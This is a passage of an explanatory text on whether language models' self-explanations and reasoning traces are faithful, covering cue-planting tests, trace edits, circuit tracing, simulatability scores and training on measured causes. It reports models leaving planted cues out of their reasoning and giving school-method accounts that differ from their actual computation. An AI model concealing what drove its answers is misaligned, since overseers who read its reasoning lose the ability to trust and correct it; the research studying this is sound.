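where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". A language model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or lower as a change and scores of 8 or higher as no change, and left out everything in between. When they checked 200 of these sentences by hand, they agreed with all the verdicts.

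Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to choose the marked sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence that would replace it.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and many readers would presumably choose it. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model continues with text about what it should find first.

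Participants answered 29.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half the questions (25), at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 isn't a whole number.) People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance, so readers can apparently follow some traces a little, while others mislead them.

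Levy and colleagues describe this as a profound disconnect between how people interpret such texts and how the models operate, but their test supports a more limited conclusion. It measures what determines the *next sentence*, and a model can present the same points in a different order without changing its solution. In the sprint example, the 60 metres also appear in the question, so deleting the sentence that repeats them removes no necessary information. A test that deletes one sentence at a time will miss causes that have a duplicate, as with the two cars in Frogger. Participants knew the rule, so the test was fair to them, but many of the dependencies they missed may have concerned the phrasing of the text more than the mathematics.

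The result still rules out reading a trace in one natural way, by picking out the sentence that seems to have led the model to its next step. Readers don't need to know which sentence that was to check whether the calculations in a trace are correct. This may be why the traces in the exam study seemed to help people recognise right answers, even though the same people rated them the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

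## Intervention tests: whether a model's stated reasons drive its choices

A Frogger rationale generator receives only the move from the agent, so we know without an experiment that its sentences don't depend on the agent's Q-values. A language model that explains its own choice is different, because the same network picks the answer and writes the explanation, often in a single reply.

The model draws its answer *a* to an input *x* from P(*a* | *x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the network's *weights*, the numbers set by training. It draws its self-explanation *R* from P(*R* | *x*, *a*, *θ*). Since both depend on *θ*, two models that give the same answer to the same question can explain it differently, and the difference may reflect how each one reached the answer. If agents A and B had been language models, one could have written that the road was clear and the other that it steps up regardless of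 what is there.

The formula allows for this but doesn't guarantee it. The computations that produce the explanation may have little connection to those that produce the answer. Language models learn to explain from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on what people approve of. Both kinds of training favour explanations that people find convincing, and neither checks them against the real causes of the answer, so experiments have to test whether the two match.

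An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but a *chain of thought*, another name for a reasoning trace, comes before the answer and can be one of its causes. The chain of thought may still leave out other causes.

### Planting a cue

The most common intervention test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C.
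3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue points to.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

An intervention test resembles the stocking study, except that a researcher can start a language model fresh as often as necessary and look for individual answers that the cue changed.

The best-known early example is a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. In one version, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 often then picked the option with that letter, but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models gave detailed reasoning for that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

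Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write long traces before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions for two of these models. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

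### Twelve models in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then again with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young picked one wrong option per question at random, and all six cues pointed to it.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace relied on the cue to reach its answer. A second method searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor". If none appeared, the trace went to a panel of three other models.

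| Cue | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

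The overall rate was 69.7% by the single judge and 82.6% by the other method. Nobody checked either against human readings of the traces. The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. In at least 43% of those cases, the word search or the panel found an acknowledgment and the single judge did not. Many of these traces presumably mention the professor's opinion and then give other grounds for the same option. A reader would know that the cue was there, but might still think the model chose the option on those other grounds.

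Some of the changes may have been accidents. Young ran each question once with each cue, and any alteration to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer. The sixth cue only moved the wrong option to first place, and answers changed to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%), which gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row were accidents, those traces had no influence to acknowledge, and the acknowledgment rate for the remaining changes would be about 50%, not 35.5%. The same correction would raise the last row only from 79.4% to about 84%. So the test probably understates acknowledgment most for the cues that affect models least, though accidents at this rate would not remove the difference between the rows.

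The sixth cue is missing from the table because it changed few answers and added no words to search for. It is also the cue most like Turpin's pattern and the position of the stockings. The 69.7% therefore covers only cues stated in words, which are the easiest to mention.

The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained very little of the difference. Young concludes that a model's family and training predict its rate better than its size does. That is hard to establish with 12 models in nine families. In the three families with two models each, the two rates differ by 12, 15 and 24 percentage points.

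DeepSeek R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% found in the 2025 study. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since and that his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly. Any of these could matter, so each figure describes R1 with particular cues and a particular judge rather than a fixed property of the model. Cornish and Rogers found an even larger difference within R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

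Final answers mention the cue much less often than the traces that precede them. In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for an explanation, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything in the trace. The count therefore shows that the final answer is a poor place to look for causes. Young interprets the gap as evidence that models recognise the cue's influence and systematically suppress it, but to show this, the researcher would have to ask for the reasons and find the cue missing.

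### Changing the reasoning instead of the question

Cue tests check whether an explanation leaves out one known cause. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for a faithful chain of thought: the answer must depend on its steps, and the steps must include every important cause. A chain of thought that omits the cue fails the second requirement, but the steps it contains may still have helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that cue tests can overstate how unfaithful a model is.

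Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning steps affect its answer by editing the trace and letting the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the wording. The answer depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and much less in others.

Sometimes a model makes the mistake on its own. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. In its trace, a model might give the longest side as 16 cm, then use the correct length, 13 cm, to calculate the perimeter. The written steps would give 33 cm, but the model's answer is 30 cm. The 13 must have come from a computation that the trace doesn't mention. Arcuschin and colleagues documented corrections of this kind in real traces.

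The same group also found unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that they looked for contradictions, such as a model that answers "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one answer must be wrong, and an argument about X and Y is unlikely to be the whole cause of both. This answers the objection that models omit causes only when an experimenter plants a cue, but it gives less information than a planted cue would about what the omitted cause was.

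Even when a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, the trace may explain little about how the model reached that answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to record their mental calculations, and it can use abbreviations that nobody else would understand.

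A language model works in similar cycles. If *S*ₖ is the text so far and *M* is the model, each cycle adds one *token*, a word or part of a word:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Here ⊕ means "followed by". Only the text passes from one cycle to the next, since the model can recompute everything else from it. Levy and colleagues call the text the *state* of the computation, meaning what a program stores so it can continue.

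They illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so that

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

A program that receives the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs the 14 to compute the next number, 42. If someone changed the 14 to 10, the program would produce 34, so an intervention test would correctly show that the 14 matters. But the list does not contain the rule for computing the next number. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work equally well, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would misread every one.

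The example shows that a text can drive a computation without describing it, but not how often language models write in such a private code. Because models learned from text that people wrote for other people, a reasonable first guess is that their words have their ordinary meaning. However, Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers. Their unqualified claim that reasoning tokens "are not a faithful explanation" goes further than this evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and a list of true intermediate results reveals part of a calculation even if it omits the rule.

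### How a model added 36 and 59

The tests so far infer causes from changes in the text a model receives or produces. Researchers can also try to measure the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and traced which features affected which others as the model produced an answer.

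For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrived at a total near 92.
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model seems to have memorised as people memorise a table.

The model answered 95, which is the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5. A rough total and an exact last digit are therefore enough to determine the answer.

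When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in school. This explanation is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and the 9 in 95 came from the estimate.

A separate experiment supports the claim that the last-digit feature causally affects the model's output. The same feature, which represents "6 plus 9", was active when the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's numbering implied a starting point of 1959, so the model could get the correct year, 1995, by adding 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

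Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation differs from its calculation because it may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance and found its own method. The Frogger system had the same split, with one process that learned to choose by getting results and another that learned to explain by copying people. Here both processes share one network's weights, but the explanation still doesn't match the calculation.

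A model's stated reasoning sometimes matches its computation. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its trace used the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step in the network. The model kept to the correct result whatever answer they suggested. It could not directly work out the cosine of 23,423, and for that problem the researchers suggested a final answer of 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the network worked backwards from 4 to produce a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to fit it.

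These cases show that the mismatch can occur, but not how often it does. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, and some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human work, so the researchers could examine only a small number of examples, and they published ones where the method had worked.

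### What self-explanations reveal about other answers

Most of the evidence so far is about failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a simulatability test to check whether a model's self-explanations help an observer predict its behavior at all. The observers were language models.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction. The researchers then take a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two details, such as age. Another model, the *predictor*, predicts what the first model will answer about the second patient. It does this once with only the first answer and once with the explanation as well. If age was decisive and is given as the reason in the explanation, the predictor should be more accurate with the explanation than without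 it.

The researchers express the improvement as *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), where Acc is the share of predictions that are correct:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) ÷ (1 − Acc_without)

The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. If the predictor is right 72% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it (invented figures), it has gained 8 of a possible 28 points, so the NSG is about 29%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

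Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets, including ones on diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. On average, every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% in NSG. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes.

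Predictors could not score 100%, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%, and one who knew Gemma-3-27B's would score 91.0%. The actual scores were 35.6% for Qwen3-32B and 34.9% for Gemma-3-27B, so most of the shortfall must come from the explanations or from how the predictors used them.

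Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. This second model had no more access to the original model's workings than a Frogger rationale generator has to an agent's.

| Model family | NSG with self-explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Published difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
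| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The self-explanations did better in every model family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from the reasoning trace, but the Gemma models wrote no trace and still had a small advantage.

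An outsider's explanation gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. By the independence argument, such an explanation contains no information about the model's workings beyond what the model's answer provides, so most of the gain must have come from helping the predictors use information they already had. For example, an outsider can point out that age usually matters in heart disease, and age usually affects the model's answer too.

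An outsider can name the right cause by knowing what commonly decides such cases, and a model can name the same cause because it used it. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these, so it doesn't show that nine tenths of a self-explanation is false. It measures only what a model's own explanation adds, which was 1.7 to 4.3 points. Even this gain need not involve anything like introspection. A model that has learned a strong association between age and heart disease will tend both to answer accordingly and to write about age, without inspecting its own decision.

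Mayne and colleagues treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal. If the goal is prediction, NSG is close to a measure of utility. An explanation can help people predict a model's choices without being faithful, as with the Pong agents, where the ball was a good basis for prediction but often not the cue the agent relied on.

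The study also counted explanations as *highly misleading* when all five predictors given the explanation predicted the second answer incorrectly. The rates were 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model listed, which the paper rounds to about 15%. It gives a rate of about 7% for the leading models of the time, with 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The definition, as stated, doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

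In the income task, changing the person's level of education raised the risk of a misleading explanation by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.6 (the paper gives both). Changing sex or race did not raise it, even though training on human approval might discourage models from mentioning them. The models seem to have had more trouble explaining a complicated use of relevant facts than mentioning embarrassing ones.

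### How both results can hold

Mayne and colleagues argue that cue tests are losing their value because capable models increasingly ignore planted cues, which leaves nothing to measure. That may be true of the best commercial models, but in the 12 models Young tested the same year, cues given in words still moved the answer to a wrong option in about a third of runs.

The two kinds of test also look at different cases. A cue test uses only the answers that a planted cue changed, and checks whether the model reports that cue. NSG averages over ordinary questions whose answers depend mostly on the facts an expert would expect. A model can report those facts well enough to make its answers more predictable, yet fail to mention a professor's opinion when the prompt includes one. The job-applicant experiment found both patterns in the same people, who accurately reported what influenced their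 judgments of an applicant's intelligence but not what influenced how much they liked the applicant.

An average gain is also compatible with serious failures. In the invented example, accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, so the observer is still wrong in one case in five, and the measure doesn't show which cases. NSG varied widely by subject, from 42.8% on the diabetes questions to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, so a good average on medical records gives little assurance about a model's account of its moral reasoning.

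### When the model has to act

In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although the same principle called for continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question. The principle was a reasonable justification for GPT-5.2's first choice, but the swap showed that it had not determined that choice.

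A 2018 driving study by Kim and colleagues had already separated *introspective explanations*, which draw on the workings of the network that controls the car, from *rationalizations*, which draw only on its output. The Frogger rationales are rationalizations in this sense. To produce introspective explanations, Kim and colleagues used a controller with an attention mechanism, which indicates the parts of the camera image that may influence its steering and speed. They trained a second network on human explanations of driving videos to describe and justify the car's behaviour in words, and aligned its attention with the controller's.

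This links the explanation to the controller in a way the Frogger generator lacks. If the controller gives no weight to a pedestrian, the aligned generator is less likely to mention one. But the words still come from people explaining what a human driver did. Two networks can also attend to the same traffic light and process it differently.

Newer systems can write out their reasoning before they act, and some of their developers rely on it. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. Of the 37 on autonomous systems, 14 made claims that depend on the written reasoning matching the model's actual reasoning. Barez and colleagues also describe a hypothetical car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign. The car then writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed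 this would look for a failure to detect the cyclist instead of a classification error.

If an agent writes before it acts, an experimenter can change the scene and the text separately. Suppose a language model plays Frogger by writing "there is a car above me, so I will wait" and then choosing a move. The experimenter can remove the car to test whether the move depends on it, or keep the car and edit the sentence to say that the lane is clear, to test whether the move depends on the sentence.

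If the frog goes forward when the car is gone but still waits after the edit, the car affected the choice and the sentence probably had little effect. The rationale would then be a correct report that played no part in the decision. However, a model that can compare the edited sentence with the board may ignore it as a mistake, even though it would have relied on a true one. If the frog steps under the car after the edit, the sentence helps control the move, and a false sentence could kill the frog.

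Part of the check is easier in chess. Suppose a model writes that it will attack the queen and then moves a knight. Anyone who knows the rules can tell whether the move matches the plan by seeing whether the knight now attacks the queen, without access to the model. If it does, the experimenter still has to put the queen on another square and see whether the knight goes to the same place, to test whether the plan drove the move.

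## Training explanations on measured causes

An intervention test produces a fact about a system, such as that it moves the knight to the same square wherever the queen stands. Researchers can also train a model to state such facts in plain language, using example sentences that come from experiments on the system instead of people's speech.

### Two training targets

A Frogger generator learns to make players' sentences more probable. If *y* is what a player said about a move, training minimises

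L_speech = −Σ log P(*y* | *s*, *a*, *s*′)

where the sum runs over the recorded moves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put the result of an experiment in place of the player's sentence. For each question *q* about a model *M*, they run a procedure *T* that finds the answer, turn the answer into a short text, and minimise

L_cause = −Σ log P(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*)

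Both formulas reward imitation, and the sentences can be equally easy to read, but L_speech does not contain the model. Replacing the model with one that works differently changes the experiments' results, and therefore the training sentences based on them, but not the players' sentences.

Take agents A and B again. A has learned to avoid cars, B earns a point for every step up, and both step up when the lane is clear. An experimenter now puts a car in the lane and runs each agent again (the sentences are invented):

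| Agent | With a car added | Sentence from players | Sentence from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waits | "The path was clear, so I moved up" | "I moved up because the path was clear" |
| B | Steps up | "The path was clear, so I moved up" | "I would have moved up anyway" |

A generator trained only on experiments with agent B would describe B correctly even if its input were still just the board and the move, because the training data would connect the generator to B. If someone then retrained B, the generator would keep describing the old agent until it was trained on new experiments.

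### Measuring a cause by removing it

The simplest experiment is to remove part of the input and run the model again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes estimating each word's influence on a classification by erasing that word. The training explanation then names the most influential word, such as "hate".

Language models often answer with some randomness, so a single rerun can be misleading. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore rerun each question four times. When a model gives an answer that the user suggested, they label the suggestion influential if the model gives that answer at most once in four reruns without the suggestion, and non-influential if it does so three or four times. They discard cases where it does so twice.

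This label misses a cause when another cause would have produced the same answer on its own, as with the two cars that each keep the frog off a square. Zhou and colleagues accept this limitation and say that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer.

### Planting preferences and asking about them

Researchers can also put the cause into the model themselves, so that they know the right explanation in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers with familiar names, each facing a different kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight *ω* between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always took the option with the higher total:

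score = *ω*₁*o*₁ + *ω*₂*o*₂ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅

Here *o*₁ to *o*₅ are the option's values on the five attributes. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

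Next they asked the models, in fresh conversations, how much weight they gave each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices or use common sense to guess the weights, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Finally, they trained each model to report the planted weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
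|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After planting, no training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The reports went from accounting for a little over a quarter of the variation in the actual weights to accounting for over half, as measured by the squared correlations. Plunkett and colleagues say the trained models' correlations are similar to the highest found for people describing their own choices.

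The last two rows show whether the training transferred to 100 new characters. Nobody had planted preferences for these characters, so the models relied on their own ideas of what, for example, Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Training in reporting helped here too. But these preferences were not random, so a model could also have reported them accurately by making a sensible guess about the character. This result is therefore weaker evidence that the models know what drives their choices. Plunkett and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the models introspect. The models may have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes, without introspecting, when they learned to choose as he would.

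### Predicting the outcome of an experiment

Li and colleagues ask models about causes that nobody planted in their weights. In one experiment, they use *activation patching*. A model reads "Paris is the capital of", which it would otherwise continue with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the output changes to "Italy". In another experiment, they add a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and check whether removing it changes the answer.

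They then trained an *explainer*, a second copy of the model, to say whether the output would change and what it would become. They trained a different model on the same task for comparison. The model under study was Qwen3-8B, and the scores show how often both parts of the explanation were right:

| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
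| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained scores probably reflect trouble with the required format as well as a lack of knowledge, since always replying "no change" would have been right about that part in roughly half the cases. The comparison between the two trained explainers is more informative because both learned from the same experiments. The copy of Qwen did better by 10 and 25 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

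With the hints, the explainer could get the same result by repeating Qwen's decision rather than examining it. Because the explainer is a copy of Qwen, it could correctly predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and working out the question itself. The explainer is also not the model that made the choice, because training changed the copy while the original stayed fixed.

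The researchers trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, and these scores come from test cases of the kind each had trained on. A third explainer learned to describe what text strengthens a pattern of activity in the network, such as the names of cities. It transferred moderately well from isolated patterns to the network's full activations, scoring about 50 out of 100, compared with 43 for the best of five untrained attempts. However, these descriptions only identify what a pattern represents, which doesn't establish whether it caused any decision.

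### Knowing a cause and mentioning it

A model that can identify a cause when asked will not necessarily mention it in its explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model's answer is that the motive is to be helpful. If Jordan *secretly* stays late, the answer is that the motive is to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

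The researchers first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models explained their decisions, they often wrote that the word had no effect. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned the word when the word had mattered or left it out when it had not, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the word's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

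Cheah and colleagues report higher scores for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer. But they give the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for the yes-or-no training and for the reinforcement learning. Agreement to three decimals in both models is unlikely, so one pair may be a copying error. Transfer between words and opinions was weak. Llama, trained on words, scored 0.178 on opinions. Qwen did not show this transfer, and training on opinions did not transfer to words.

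Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to end each answer with a line such as "RELIED ON: your suggested answer" or "RELIED ON: none". They scored these lines by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the line credits and the share of non-influential suggestions that it leaves out. Guessing gives 0.50.

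| Training | Balanced accuracy of the final line |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| None, but with instructions to name only what changed the answer | 0.51 |
| Acknowledging influence in the reasoning | 0.50 |
| Final line, with labels shuffled between examples | 0.50 |
| Final line, with measured labels | 0.86 |

The model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 for doing so there, but the final line didn't improve. Training on shuffled labels is the closest these studies come to directly comparing the two training targets. The shuffled examples used the same sentences in the same style but without the link to what had caused each answer, and the model learned nothing about causes from them.

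Zhou and colleagues trained a model on four sources of information: users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools and another AI's answers. The improvement carried over in part to two sources not used in training. The score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for claims of expertise, but both gains shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts. The score barely improved for notes in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. Training on users' suggestions alone lowered the score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nobody.

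### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Training can also reward an explanation for letting an observer predict what the model does on other inputs. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe how it handles a class of cases, and separately give it a case from that class. A scorer then checks whether the description fits the model's behaviour.

They began with something they could score exactly. A model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half the coins, it also learned to state that chance. For 40 others, the researchers rewarded it for stating a chance *p* that fitted its own simulated flips. With *h* heads in *n* flips, the reward is

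*h* log *p* + (*n* − *h*) log(1 − *p*)

For seven heads in ten flips, the reward is −6.1 if the stated chance of heads is 0.7, −6.9 if it is 0.5 and −7.6 if it is 0.9, so the model does best by reporting its actual behavior. The researchers tested the last ten coins without this reward. On these, the fit between stated and actual chances (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true chances of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

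In the second task, Llama-3.1-8B described in two or three sentences of ordinary language when it refuses a certain kind of request, such as one for hate speech. A jury of language models then judged whether its responses followed the rule it had stated. The normalized simulatability gain on 400 new requests rose from −0.09 before training to 0.81 after. In another test, an outside model used the stated rule to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

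Without extra constraints, models tended to claim that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may be true by the model's idea of safety, but nobody can predict from it what the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific conditions and gave the jurors conflicting ethical views, so that the jurors would disagree about a vague rule.

The method can also work in reverse, by training the behaviour to match the explanation. In Frogger, this would mean teaching agent B to wait for cars rather than to say that it doesn't. In the experiment, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the simulatability gain was −0.29. The explanations stayed vague, so they were a poor guide even to the improved behaviour.

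### High scores without faithfulness

Pres and colleagues mention a hypothetical model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Suppose its explanation is that it refuses to help with violence. If every violent request in the test contains the word and no harmless one does, this explanation predicts every refusal. It would fail on a harmless request that contains the word, such as a question about why a film was a box-office bomb. A score based on prediction therefore reveals that the explanation is wrong only if the test includes cases where the stated reason and the real one lead to different decisions.

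It also depends on the observer. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models acting as observers can bypass the explanations. A capable observer may predict the answer from the question alone, so a good prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped. The simulatability gain subtracts the observer's accuracy without the explanation, which removes much of this problem but not the one with the film.

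A simple rule can also do well on tests of whether an explanation names a cause. Zhou and colleagues point out that attributing the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match would score between 0.76 and 0.89, about as well as their trained model. The rule works because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. A fairer test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than guessing. On that test, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, a real improvement but smaller than the headline figure.

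Even a correct "RELIED ON" line leaves out how the suggestion influenced the model. The label would be the same whether the model deferred to the user or the suggestion reminded it of a fact. The model's reasoning often contains a draft of the line, and the final version contradicted the draft in 2% of such cases before training and 26% after.

### From planted causes to ordinary ones

The measured causes are simple: a coin's bias is one number, Macbeth's taste in flats is five numbers, and a user's suggestion is one sentence that can be removed. Mayne and colleagues object that tests which change one thing at a time miss how facts combine in a capable model's decisions. For instance, a car may matter only if there is no log to jump to.

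Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model's reasoning when it helped an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. They tried both simple and more natural changes. Training worked very well when the change removed a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion. On one dataset, the observer detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%. In one case, the trained model wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

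When another model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with the related questions, or vice versa. Training on cues also did little for cues against an option. A score combining detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour.

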